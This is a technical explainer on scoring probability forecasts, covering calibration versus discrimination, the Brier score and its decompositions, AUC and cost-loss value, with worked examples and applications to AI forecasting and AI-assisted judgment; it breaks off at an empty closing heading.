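# Calibration and discrimination in evaluations of AI forecasting and AI-assisted judgment

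## What makes a probability forecast good?

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. Meteorologists have made such forecasts for more than a century. Doctors and bankers make them too, and AI systems now make them both on their own and as assistants to people. To judge whether an AI system forecasts well, or helps a person forecast well, evaluators must compare the forecasts with the outcomes, which are recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry, because it left a 30% chance of that. A single forecast is therefore rarely enough to judge a forecaster, and a set of forecasts can be good in two different ways.

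Two imaginary forecasters, Ann and Ben, each give a chance of rain for the same 100 days. It rains on 30 of them, so the base rate (the share of days on which the event happens) is 30%. Ann says 30% every day. Her number is correct in the sense that it rains on 30% of the days for which she says 30%, but nobody could use it to pick a day for a picnic. Ben says 30% on 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them (10%). He says 90% on the other 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them (60%). Both of his numbers are far too high, but rain is six times as likely on his 90% days as on his 30% days, so a listener who has followed him for a while can plan around the difference.

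Ann has calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that, over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, one would expect rain on about 80% of them (reproduced in *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). Ben has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, which Ann lacks entirely. Meteorologists call a forecast like hers "climatological", and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such forecasts are calibrated by construction.

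Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone with Ben's record could replace every 30% with 10% and every 90% with 60%, which would fix his calibration and preserve his discrimination. This is recalibration, adjusting forecasts by a fixed rule so that they better match observed frequencies. No such rule helps Ann, because she gives the same forecast every day and the rule would turn it into the same new number each time.

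### One score for a run of forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. For N forecasts f, each with its outcome o,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the day stays dry, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

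Ann scores 0.49 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.09 on each of the 70 dry ones, which averages to 0.21. Ben's average, over his two kinds of day, is also 0.21. They get the same score even though Ann has no information about tomorrow and Ben has a good deal of it but expresses it badly.

The score also depends on the questions. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two diagnosticians who estimate the chance that each of their patients has a certain disease. The first gets a better score (0.13) than the second (0.23), but only the second does better than someone who gives every patient the same estimate, equal to the share of patients who have the disease. Among the first diagnostician's patients that share is 10%, and saying "10%" for everyone would score 0.09. Among the second's it is 45%, and saying "45%" for everyone would score about 0.25.

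The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, which makes it a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports a probability x. Her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which simplifies to 0.21 + (x − 0.7)². Lower scores are better, so she does best to report 0.7. If the score were the absolute difference instead, her expected score would be 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x. She would then do best to report 100%, for an expected score of 0.30 rather than the 0.42 she would get by reporting 70%. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule because it rewards exaggeration.

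Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment; quality, the match between forecasts and what happened; and value, the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. A proper scoring rule encourages consistency but does not ensure quality or value. A forecaster who faithfully reports mistaken beliefs can still forecast poorly.

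There is more than one proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several agencies' daily forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecasts have an infinitely bad logarithmic score, because they gave a probability of zero to something that then occurred. Two proper scores can therefore rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders, which is another reason to examine what lies behind a single score.

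### How to read a reliability diagram

The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. Each point represents a group of forecasts with similar probabilities. Its horizontal position is the forecast probability, and its vertical position is the share of the events that happened. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point is on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. Ann's diagram has a single point, on the diagonal at 30%. Ben's has two points, both well below the diagonal.

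Real records are less regular. Silva Filho and colleagues plot a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck, an American meteorologist, published in 1920. He gave a probability between 40% and 49% on 15 occasions, and rain followed on 8 of them, or 53%, so that point is a little above the diagonal. Rain followed 7 of his 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which closely matches what he stated. His forecasts in the upper half of the scale were about ten percentage points too low. The diagram shows 100% for forecasts above 90%, but that point represents only one forecast, so a careful diagram also prints the number of forecasts for each point.

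Ben also has a real counterpart. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the Brier score, tabulates 85 rain forecasts in five groups. From the lowest group to the highest, it rained after 7%, 10%, 29%, 40% and 50% of the forecasts. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, as it should be, but the top group held forecasts of 80% and above, and half of those days were dry. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

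Another common shape is a line that is too flat, above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones. For instance, events given 5% happen 20% of the time, and events given 95% happen 80% of the time. This is over-extremity, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than one's knowledge warrants. Pulling every forecast toward the middle corrects this. Most authors call it overconfidence, but "confidence" also has a narrower meaning, discussed below. Ben is not over-extreme in this sense, because although his 90% should move toward the middle, his 30% should move away from it, to 10%.

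If the line is perfectly flat, the forecaster has no discrimination, because the events happen equally often whatever the forecast was. But the diagram gives only a partial view of discrimination. A steep line is weak evidence of it if nearly all the forecasts fall in one group near the base rate.

### What percent correct throws away

Many evaluations report a simpler measure, the share of forecasts that were right. Meteorologists learned early to distrust it. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had correctly forecast tornadoes on 28 of the 51 occasions when they occurred, with 72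 false alarms. That was a real achievement, but percent correct ranked his forecasts below never predicting a tornado.

Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts. Scoring probability forecasts by percent correct loses further information, because each probability must first be turned into a yes or a no, usually by cutting at 50%. A forecast of 51% then counts the same as one of 99%. Dimitriadis and colleagues state formally that the misclassification rate, which is 100% minus percent correct, does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

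| Forecasts | Brier score | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 30% every day | 0.21 | 70% |
| Ben: 30% or 90% | 0.21 | 78% |
| Ben after recalibration: 10% or 60% | 0.15 | 78% |

Percent correct reflects the fact that Ben knows more than Ann. But it doesn't change when his forecasts are recalibrated, because none of them cross the 50% line, even though recalibration lowers his Brier score by more than a quarter.

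### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

Every number so far has been the probability of an event. Many studies, especially those of people working with AI, instead ask the participant to pick an answer ("no rain", "benign", "option C") and then say how sure she is that it is right. On a yes-or-no question, one number can be converted into the other (a 20% chance of rain is the answer "no rain" held with 80% confidence), but the two kinds of study measure different skills.

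Carla, a hypothetical forecaster, gives a 90% chance of rain on half of the days and a 10% chance on the other half. It rains on nine in ten of the first set and one in ten of the second, so her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is excellent. If we convert her forecasts into answers of "rain" or "no rain", she always has 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten. But she is as confident when she is wrong as when she is right, so her confidence doesn't help a listener decide which of her answers to doubt.

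Carla lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates one's correct answers from one's wrong ones. Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean the ability to recognize when one's own thinking has succeeded. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways to measure it from trial-by-trial confidence and accuracy. The paper warns that a simple correlation between the two also picks up response biases, such as a habit of giving high or low ratings throughout. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* uses two criteria for accurate confidence, and a person can meet either one without the other. Confidence should be higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones, and average confidence should match average performance, which is the counterpart of calibration.

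There is some evidence that people are poor judges of how much they know about the future. In Yates's forecasting study, participants tended to answer 50% when they felt they knew little about an event, but how much they claimed to know was only minimally related to how good their forecasts were.

Event probabilities and confidence differ more when there are more than two possible answers. A classifier that identifies irises might give 70% to one species, 10% to a second and 20% to a third. Some researchers check only the confidence in the top answer, here 70%. Silva Filho and colleagues consider this a legitimate test but a much weaker one than checking all three probabilities, and they complain that later authors often miss the difference.

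### From weather to psychology and machine learning

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried in 1950 that scoring systems tempted forecasters to aim for a good score instead of saying what they thought. He wanted a score that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and halving his figures makes them comparable with modern ones. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the days. The forecasts score 0.19 on his scale, while saying 30% every time would score 0.42.

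Fifteen years later, the US weather service began attaching rain probabilities to its public forecasts across the country, which produced long records to study. In 1973, Allan Murphy published the partition of the Brier score that most later work uses. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. A later analysis of the service's rain forecasts, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, found them fairly well calibrated but "lacking to some degree" in discrimination.

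Psychologists adopted both the score and its partition to study human judgment. Yates thought that by 1982 they emphasized calibration, perhaps to the neglect of more important things. Machine learning practitioners followed when they noticed that many algorithms produce probabilities that are too extreme unless corrected. A spam filter's "70% chance of spam" can be tested in the same way as a forecaster's 70% chance of rain.

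The meanings of these terms vary between fields. In meteorology, "reliability" often names the component of the Brier score that measures calibration error, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse. "Resolution" is the component that rewards sorting questions into groups whose event frequencies differ from the base rate, so higher is better. But Yates describes an older version of "resolution" for which lower is better. In studies of metacognition, the word means a correlation between confidence and correctness, and *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses it this way. Below, "calibration error" replaces the meteorologists' "reliability", and "discrimination" refers to events unless the text says it refers to answers.

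Suppose Ann starts consulting an AI system and her forecasts become the same as Ben's. Her Brier score stays at 0.21, although she can now tell wet days from dry ones and has lost her calibration. Suppose instead that Ben consults one and learns only to say 10% and 60% in place of 30% and 90%. His score improves to 0.15, although he is no better at telling wet days from dry ones. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether AI help changed calibration, discrimination or both.

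## How can one accuracy score be split into calibration and discrimination?

Ann and Ben both scored 0.21, but for different reasons. Allan Murphy's 1973 partition measures these reasons separately by splitting the Brier score into one part for calibration, one for how well the forecaster sorts the questions, and one that depends only on the questions. The algebra is easier to follow with two forecasters whose records are more symmetrical than Ann's and Ben's.

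Forecasters A and B answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions. The answer is yes for 100 of them, so the base rate is 50%. A says 30% on 100 questions, of which 30 turn out yes, and 70% on the other 100, of which 70 turn out yes, so her probabilities match the frequencies exactly. B says 10% on 100 questions, of which 25 turn out yes, and 90% on the other 100, of which 75 turn out yes. He sorts the questions better than A does, but his probabilities are too extreme.

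Both forecasters score 0.21. When A says 30%, she scores 0.49 on the 30 events that happen and 0.09 on the 70 that don't, which averages 0.21. Her 70% forecasts have the same average by symmetry. When B says 10%, he scores 0.81 on the 25 events that happen and 0.01 on the 75 that don't, which also averages 0.21.

### Murphy's partition, step by step

Take all the questions that received the same forecast f, and let p be the share of them on which the event happened. An outcome o is either 0 or 1, so o² equals o, and both average to p within the group. The average of (f − o)² over the group is therefore

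f² − 2fp + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is the squared difference between the forecast and how often the event happened. The term p(1 − p) is the score the forecaster would have received in this group by forecasting p. For B's 10% forecasts, the two terms are 0.0225 and 0.1875, which add to 0.21.

The next step is to average over all the groups, weighting each by its number of questions. The average of (f − p)² is the calibration error. According to Yates, the meteorologist Frederick Sanders had worked out this partition by 1963, apparently before anyone else. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts that Murphy refined Sanders's partition and earlier ones of his own. He went further by splitting the average of p(1 − p).

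Let b be the base rate. The average of p over all questions is b, so the average of p(1 − p) is b minus the average of p². The average of (p − b)² is the average of p² minus b². Putting these together,

average of p(1 − p) = b(1 − b) − average of (p − b)²

The average of (p − b)² is the resolution, and b(1 − b) is the uncertainty. So

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. It is zero if the event happens equally often whatever the forecast was. Its maximum is the uncertainty, which it reaches only when the events in each group either all happened or all didn't.

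| | A | B | B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30%, 70% | 10%, 90% | 25%, 75% |
| Observed frequencies | 30%, 70% | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

A reliability diagram shows both components. B's points lie 15 percentage points from the diagonal, so his calibration error is 0.15². They lie 25 percentage points from a horizontal line at the base rate, so his resolution is 0.25². The same arithmetic explains why Ann and Ben tie. Ben's calibration error and resolution are both 0.06 and cancel out, while Ann's are both zero.

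If an AI assistant turned A's record into B's, her resolution and her calibration error would both rise by 0.0225, and her Brier score would not change. Whenever two forecasters answer the same questions and get the same Brier score, any difference in resolution is matched by an equal difference in calibration error. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that neither forecaster can then be better on both components.

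### Subtracting one score from another

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same components without algebra on groups, using three Brier scores: those of the original forecasts, the forecasts recalibrated to the observed frequencies, and a constant forecast of the base rate. For B, these scores are 0.21, 0.1875 and 0.25. Calibration error is how much recalibration lowers the score (0.21 − 0.1875 = 0.0225). Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the base-rate score (0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625). Uncertainty is the base-rate score (0.25).

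B could lower his score from 0.21 to 0.1875 by recalibrating, if his future record resembled his past one. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that no statistical correction improves resolution, so to get below 0.1875 he would have to sort the questions differently.

The score left after recalibration equals uncertainty minus resolution, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls it the refinement score. A forecaster may be able to reduce part of it using evidence he already has. Suppose B's notes could have separated his 10% group into 50 questions on which the event happens 15% of the time and 50 on which it happens 35% of the time, and his 90% group into equal halves at 85% and 65%. Using those notes, he could have scored 0.1775 instead of 0.1875. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) treats the information lost between the evidence and the forecast as a separate component, which is 0.01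 here. Only better evidence could reduce the remaining 0.1775.

Splitting the score changes how the solar-flare forecasts described earlier compare. The Korean agency narrowly beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues find that the Korean forecasts had a much smaller calibration error (0.007 against 0.034), while Trinity's were better at separating flare days from quiet ones (0.052 against 0.035 on their equivalent of resolution). After recalibration, Trinity's forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.16 and the Korean ones about 0.18. An agency choosing between them on the original Brier score alone would have picked the less informative set. The best forecasts in the comparison, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, did best on both components.

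Resolution measures knowledge beyond the base rate, which can be a weak benchmark. Siegert examined 27 years of model forecasts of European summer temperature, a period with a clear warming trend, using a score for temperatures that splits in the same way. When he replaced the long-run climate benchmark with one that extrapolated from the previous summer, the resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043. Almost half of the model's apparent skill could therefore have come from the previous summer's temperature.

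The market price is the natural benchmark for AI agents that forecast on prediction markets. *Foresight Arena* (2026) defines an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. Both forecast the same questions, so the uncertainty term cancels, and the edge equals the agent's gain in resolution plus its advantage in calibration. A well-functioning market has a calibration error near zero, so an agent can beat it only if its gain in resolution exceeds its own calibration error. If A were the market and B the agent, B would have higher resolution than the market but an edge of exactly zero.

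Two sets of probabilities can also match on calibration and differ on resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several measures of how sure a language model is of its answers, so here the "event" is that an answer is correct. Expected calibration error, a common measure based on the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, was 0.036 for the confidence that the models put into words and 0.043 for a measure based on behavioral consensus, a difference within sampling error. But the consensus measure had more than double the resolution. The comparison is rough because the pooled calibration figures cover different questions for each measure.

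### AUC and the order of forecasts

AUC measures discrimination using only the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. A forecaster with no discrimination gets 0.5, and one who ranks every event that happened above every event that didn't gets 1.

The example has 100 events that happened and 100 that did not, which makes 10,000 pairs. A gave 70% to 70 of the events that happened and to 30 of those that didn't. Her forecasts are in the right order for 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs, in the wrong order for 30 × 30 = 900, and tied for the other 4,200. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000, or 0.70. B has 5,625 pairs in the right order, 625 in the wrong order and 3,750 ties, for an AUC of 0.75.

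AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which came to forecasting from signal detection. To draw it, an analyst picks a threshold, treats every forecast above it as a "yes", and plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that raised a false alarm. The analyst then repeats this at other thresholds. At a threshold of 50%, A catches 70% of events and raises false alarms on 30% of non-events, while B catches 75% of events and raises false alarms on 25% of non-events.

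A strictly increasing adjustment always turns a higher forecast into a higher forecast. It preserves the order of every pair, including ties, so it leaves AUC unchanged. Recalibrating B's forecasts from 10% and 90% to 25% and 75% keeps his AUC at 0.75, as would an absurd adjustment to 1% and 2%. Resolution doesn't change either, because the groups and their frequencies stay the same. An adjustment that merges groups can lower both measures. If B replaced both of his forecasts with 50%, his AUC would drop to 0.5 and his resolution to zero.

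AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it also works for ratings that are not probabilities. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had twelve language models do a task and then rate it from 1 to 10 on several scales, including their confidence and the effort it took. They computed AUC directly from the ratings to find which ones best separated correct from incorrect answers, reversing the effort scale because more effort went with more failure. Calibration error and resolution need probabilities, so they first had to estimate those from the ratings.

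AUC contains no information about calibration, so it can't replace an overall score. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that language models with no special training for the task, including GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5, discriminated better than chance but got worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, mostly because they were poorly calibrated. Among models that the researchers trained for the task, the one with the best AUC (0.820) and the best Brier score (0.177) was not the best calibrated. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, nearly matched the trained models on calibration but by construction did not improve discrimination.

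### Yates's decomposition and the gap

In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates set out a different split, which needs no groups of equal forecasts. It starts from a general fact about two lists of numbers: their mean squared difference is the variance of the difference plus the squared difference between the means. Applied to forecasts and outcomes, this gives

Brier score = uncertainty + variance of the forecasts + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance

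The covariance of forecasts and outcomes is positive if forecasts tend to be higher for events that happen. Yates thought it was close to the essence of forecasting skill. For yes-or-no events, it equals the difference between the mean forecast for events that happened and the mean forecast for events that did not, multiplied by the uncertainty.

A's mean forecast is 58% for the events that happened (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%) and 42% for those that did not. Her gap is 16 percentage points, and her covariance is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. B's means are 70% and 30%, so his gap is 40 points and his covariance is 0.10. Both have an overall mean forecast of 50%, equal to the base rate, so the overall bias term is zero.

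A: 0.25 + 0.04 + 0 − 0.08 = 0.21

B: 0.25 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.21

The decomposition suits small samples in which few questions receive the same forecast. Yates asked 38 people for the probability that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games. The best forecaster had a Brier score of 0.176 and a gap of 28 points between the average chance given to home teams in games they won and in games they lost. A participant just above the middle of the ranking scored 0.243 with a gap of under 3 points. Bias hurt this person's score most, because their mean forecast was 15 points below the home teams' win rate. The worst forecaster scored 0.369 and had a negative gap, having given home teams a higher average chance in the games they lost. Only nine of the 38 scored better than they would have by forecasting 65% every time.

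Yates also divided the variance of the forecasts into the minimum needed to produce the observed gap and an excess, which he read as a response to things unrelated to the event. That reading is too harsh on a forecaster like A. All but 0.0064 of her variance of 0.04 counts as excess, even though she is perfectly calibrated and the differences between her forecasts match real differences in frequency. Her excess would be zero only if she gave one forecast to all the events that happened and another to all those that did not, which takes perfect foresight. Merkle and Hartman also say the excess is hard to compare across forecasters because it depends on the covariance.

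### How stretching widens the gap

The gap is easy to understand, since it means that on average the forecaster gave 58% to things that happened and 42% to things that did not. But it isn't a pure measure of discrimination, because it also grows if the forecaster merely makes more extreme forecasts.

Suppose that A learns nothing new but decides to sound more decisive. She now says 10% where she used to say 30%, and 90% where she used to say 70%. The events still happen for 30% of the first group of questions and 70% of the second. Her mean forecast rises to 66% for events that happened and falls to 34% for events that did not, so the gap between the two doubles from 16 to 32 points.

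| | A | A stretched | B | B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30%, 70% | 10%, 90% | 10%, 90% | 25%, 75% |
| Gap | 16 points | 32 points | 40 points | 25 points |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

Her AUC and resolution are unchanged, and her Brier score is now no better than if she had said 50% every time. Her gap of 32 points is also wider than B's 25 points after recalibration, even though B knows more. If a study gave people an AI assistant and reported only a wider gap, readers couldn't tell whether those people had learned to tell the questions apart or had just become more confident.

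The gap is a fair measure when both forecasters are calibrated. For a calibrated forecaster the forecast equals the observed frequency in every group, so the variance of the forecasts is the resolution, and so is the covariance. The gap is the covariance divided by the uncertainty, which means that

gap = resolution / uncertainty

For A the gap is 0.04/0.25, or 16 points, and for the recalibrated B it is 0.0625/0.25, or 25 points. So among calibrated forecasters answering the same questions, a wider gap always means more resolution. B's original gap of 40 points overstates his advantage because 15 of those points come from his over-extreme forecasts. Conversely, a forecaster who knows a lot but hedges everything toward 50% has a gap that is too small for what he knows.

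*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rearranges Yates's terms with the aim of making each one zero for a perfect forecaster and positive for everyone else, which Yates's variance term is not. One new term measures how far the spread of the forecasts differs from the spread of the outcomes, another measures how far their correlation falls short of perfect, and the last is the bias term as before. A's score is 0.09 for spread plus 0.12 for correlation. When she stretches her forecasts, the same trade appears. The spread term improves to 0.01, but the correlation term worsens to 0.24, even though the correlation itself stays at 0.4. Matching the spread of the outcomes is therefore a poor aim for an imperfect forecaster, even though a perfect forecaster would match it.

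### Starting from the forecast or from the outcome

Resolution and discrimination are similar, and many authors use the words interchangeably, but they are usually defined differently. Resolution conditions on the forecast, comparing how often the event happened on questions that got 10% with how often it happened on questions that got 90%. Discrimination conditions on the outcome, comparing the forecasts for events that happened with the forecasts for events that did not. AUC and the gap both condition on the outcome.

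Resolution therefore ignores direction. Yates imagined a market analyst who gives a price a 20% chance of rising on occasions when it always rises and a 70% chance on occasions when it never does. If he gives the two forecasts equally often, his resolution is 0.25, the maximum, but his AUC is zero because he ranks every pair in the wrong order. Yates pointed out that an investor who bought on the analyst's 20% and sold on his 70% would make a fortune, but the investor would first have to discover the reversal. An investor who took the forecasts at face value would lose heavily, and for them the Brier score of 0.565 is a better guide.

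Some modern versions of the split rule this case out. Dimitriadis and colleagues allow recalibration to make different forecasts equal but not to reverse their order. If the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as A's and B's do, this method gives the same components as Murphy's. The backward analyst's components differ because his best permitted recalibration is to say 50% every time. His discrimination component is therefore zero, and all of his score's excess over 0.25 counts as miscalibration.

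Even when events happen more often at higher forecasts, resolution and AUC can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose a third forecaster, C, answers the same 200 questions. She says 100% on 40 of them and is right every time. On the other 160 she says 37.5%, and the event happens on 60. She is calibrated. Her resolution is 0.0625, the same as B's, but her AUC is 0.70, the same as A's. Resolution squares each forecast's distance from the base rate, so her 40 certain forecasts add a lot to it. AUC credits them only for being ranked higher, and the other 60 events that happened are tied with all those that did not. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) also warns that two sets of judgments with identical resolution can favor opposite decisions, depending on how high a probability someone needs before acting.

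Hebling Vieira also describes a full partition of the Brier score that conditions on the outcome. Its discrimination term is the variance of the two mean forecasts, which equals the gap squared times the uncertainty. Stretching the forecasts therefore inflates this term even more than it inflates the gap. When A stretches her forecasts, the term quadruples from 0.0064 to 0.0256. In a given paper, "discrimination" may refer to AUC, Murphy's resolution, the gap or this variance, and only AUC and resolution are unaffected by stretching.

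### The logarithmic score and other proper scores

Siegert's three subtractions work with any scoring rule. An evaluator scores the issued forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate with the same rule and takes the differences. The Brier score is special because these differences are also squared distances in the reliability diagram.

Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved the general result for strictly proper scores, those for which an honest report is the only best report. (DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar one for yes-or-no events in 1982, which he discovered while writing.) Every such score comes with two quantities. The entropy of p is the expected score of someone who forecasts p when the true chance is p. The divergence between f and p is the extra penalty that a forecaster can expect for saying f instead.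 Calibration error is then the average divergence between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and those frequencies, and uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (f − p)², which gives back Murphy's formula. For the logarithmic score they are

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

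divergence = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

On the logarithmic score, A and B no longer tie. The uncertainty is 0.69 for both. A has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.08, for a score of 0.61. B has a calibration error of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.13, for a worse score of 0.65. On 50 of the 200 questions, B gave only a 10% chance to what happened, and the logarithmic score penalizes such large errors more heavily, relative to milder ones, than the Brier score does. After recalibration, B would score 0.56 and beat A.

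The choice of score can therefore decide whether A or B gets the better total, but B has the higher resolution on both scores, and Bröcker's work implies that he would have it on any strictly proper score. This is because anyone with B's forecasts could imitate A's. Suppose we swap a random tenth of B's low forecasts with a random tenth of his high ones. On average, the event now happens on 70% of the high group (67.5 from the 90 that stayed and 2.5 from the 10 that moved in) and on 30% of the low group. If we relabel the groups 70% and 30%, the result is statistically the same as A's record. In Bröcker's terms, B's forecasts are "sufficient" for A's, and he proves that a sufficient set never has less resolution than the other. He adds that this doesn't settle how the total scores will rank unless both sets are calibrated.

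Many pairs of forecasters have no such relation, and even their ranking by resolution may depend on the score. The Korean and Dublin flare forecasts kept the same ranking by resolution when the score changed. On the logarithmic score, the Korean calibration error is infinite because that one forecast gave zero probability to an event that occurred, but the discrimination component is still finite, at 0.085, compared with 0.128 for Trinity College Dublin.

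## Which component matters to someone who must act on a forecast?

Whether B's better sorting is worth more than A's better calibration depends on what the listener has to decide. Meteorologists study such choices with the cost-loss model, which dates from the 1950s. Suppose a fruit grower can protect her crop from frost tonight at a cost C. If she leaves it unprotected and frost comes, she loses L. The model assumes that protection works completely. When the chance of frost is p, going unprotected costs her pL on average, while protecting costs C whatever happens. She should therefore protect when

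p > C/L

If protection costs $2,000 and frost would destroy $10,000 worth of fruit, a fruit grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. This threshold is the cost-loss ratio, C/L, and it is the only information about a user that the cost-loss model uses. For severe weather, the ratio is usually small. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, concentrates on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 because they are more typical in practice.

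### What A's and B's users pay

Forecasters A and B tied on the Brier score over 200 questions. Suppose each has a user with C/L = 0.2 who uses the forecast probabilities without adjusting them.

A's forecasts are all either 30% or 70%. Both are above the 20% threshold, so her user protects on all 200 questions and pays 200 × 0.2L = 40L, or 0.200L per question.

B forecasts either 10% or 90%. B's user buys protection on the 100 questions with a 90% forecast, which costs 100 × 0.2L = 20L. She goes unprotected on the other 100, where 25 events occur and cost her 25L. Her total is 45L, or 0.225L per question.

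When B forecasts 10%, the actual risk is 25%, which is high enough to justify protection. His user would have saved money by ignoring his forecasts and protecting every time. Recalibration would lower her cost to 0.200L, but no further. His extra discrimination saves her nothing because the risk in both of his groups is above the 20% threshold for protecting.

Now let C/L = 0.5. Both users protect on the 100 questions with the higher forecast, which costs 50L. On the other 100, A's user suffers 30 losses and B's suffers 25. A's user pays 80L in total, or 0.400L per question, and B's pays 75L, or 0.375L. B's poor calibration does no harm here, because each of his forecasts is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

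| Cost per question, in units of L | C/L = 0.2 | C/L = 0.5 | C/L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| B after recalibration | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Base rate only | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.400 |

Meteorologists turn such costs into a "value", which *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) defines as the saving over using the base rate alone, divided by the saving that perfect foresight would bring. At C/L = 0.5, A's forecasts have a value of 0.4 and B's have a value of 0.5. At C/L = 0.2, A's value is zero and B's is −0.25. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that a forecast is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. If those users know only the base rate, acting and not acting have the same expected cost.

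Some published values assume a user who, unlike B's, knows how to adjust for the forecaster's miscalibration. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates an AI system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result. At C/L = 0.2, the expense for B's user under this method would be 0.200L, because she could start protecting at a forecast of 10%. She could get her expense that low once she knew how B's forecasts tend to err. The figure therefore measures the potential value of his forecasts and leaves out the cost of his miscalibration.

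A yes-or-no forecast gives users less flexibility than a probability, since someone else has already chosen the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI system that gives probabilities with one that gives yes-or-no forecasts. For unusually high temperatures one day ahead, the yes-or-no forecasts had value only for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, while the probabilities had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The two systems are different models, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

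### Ranking cases

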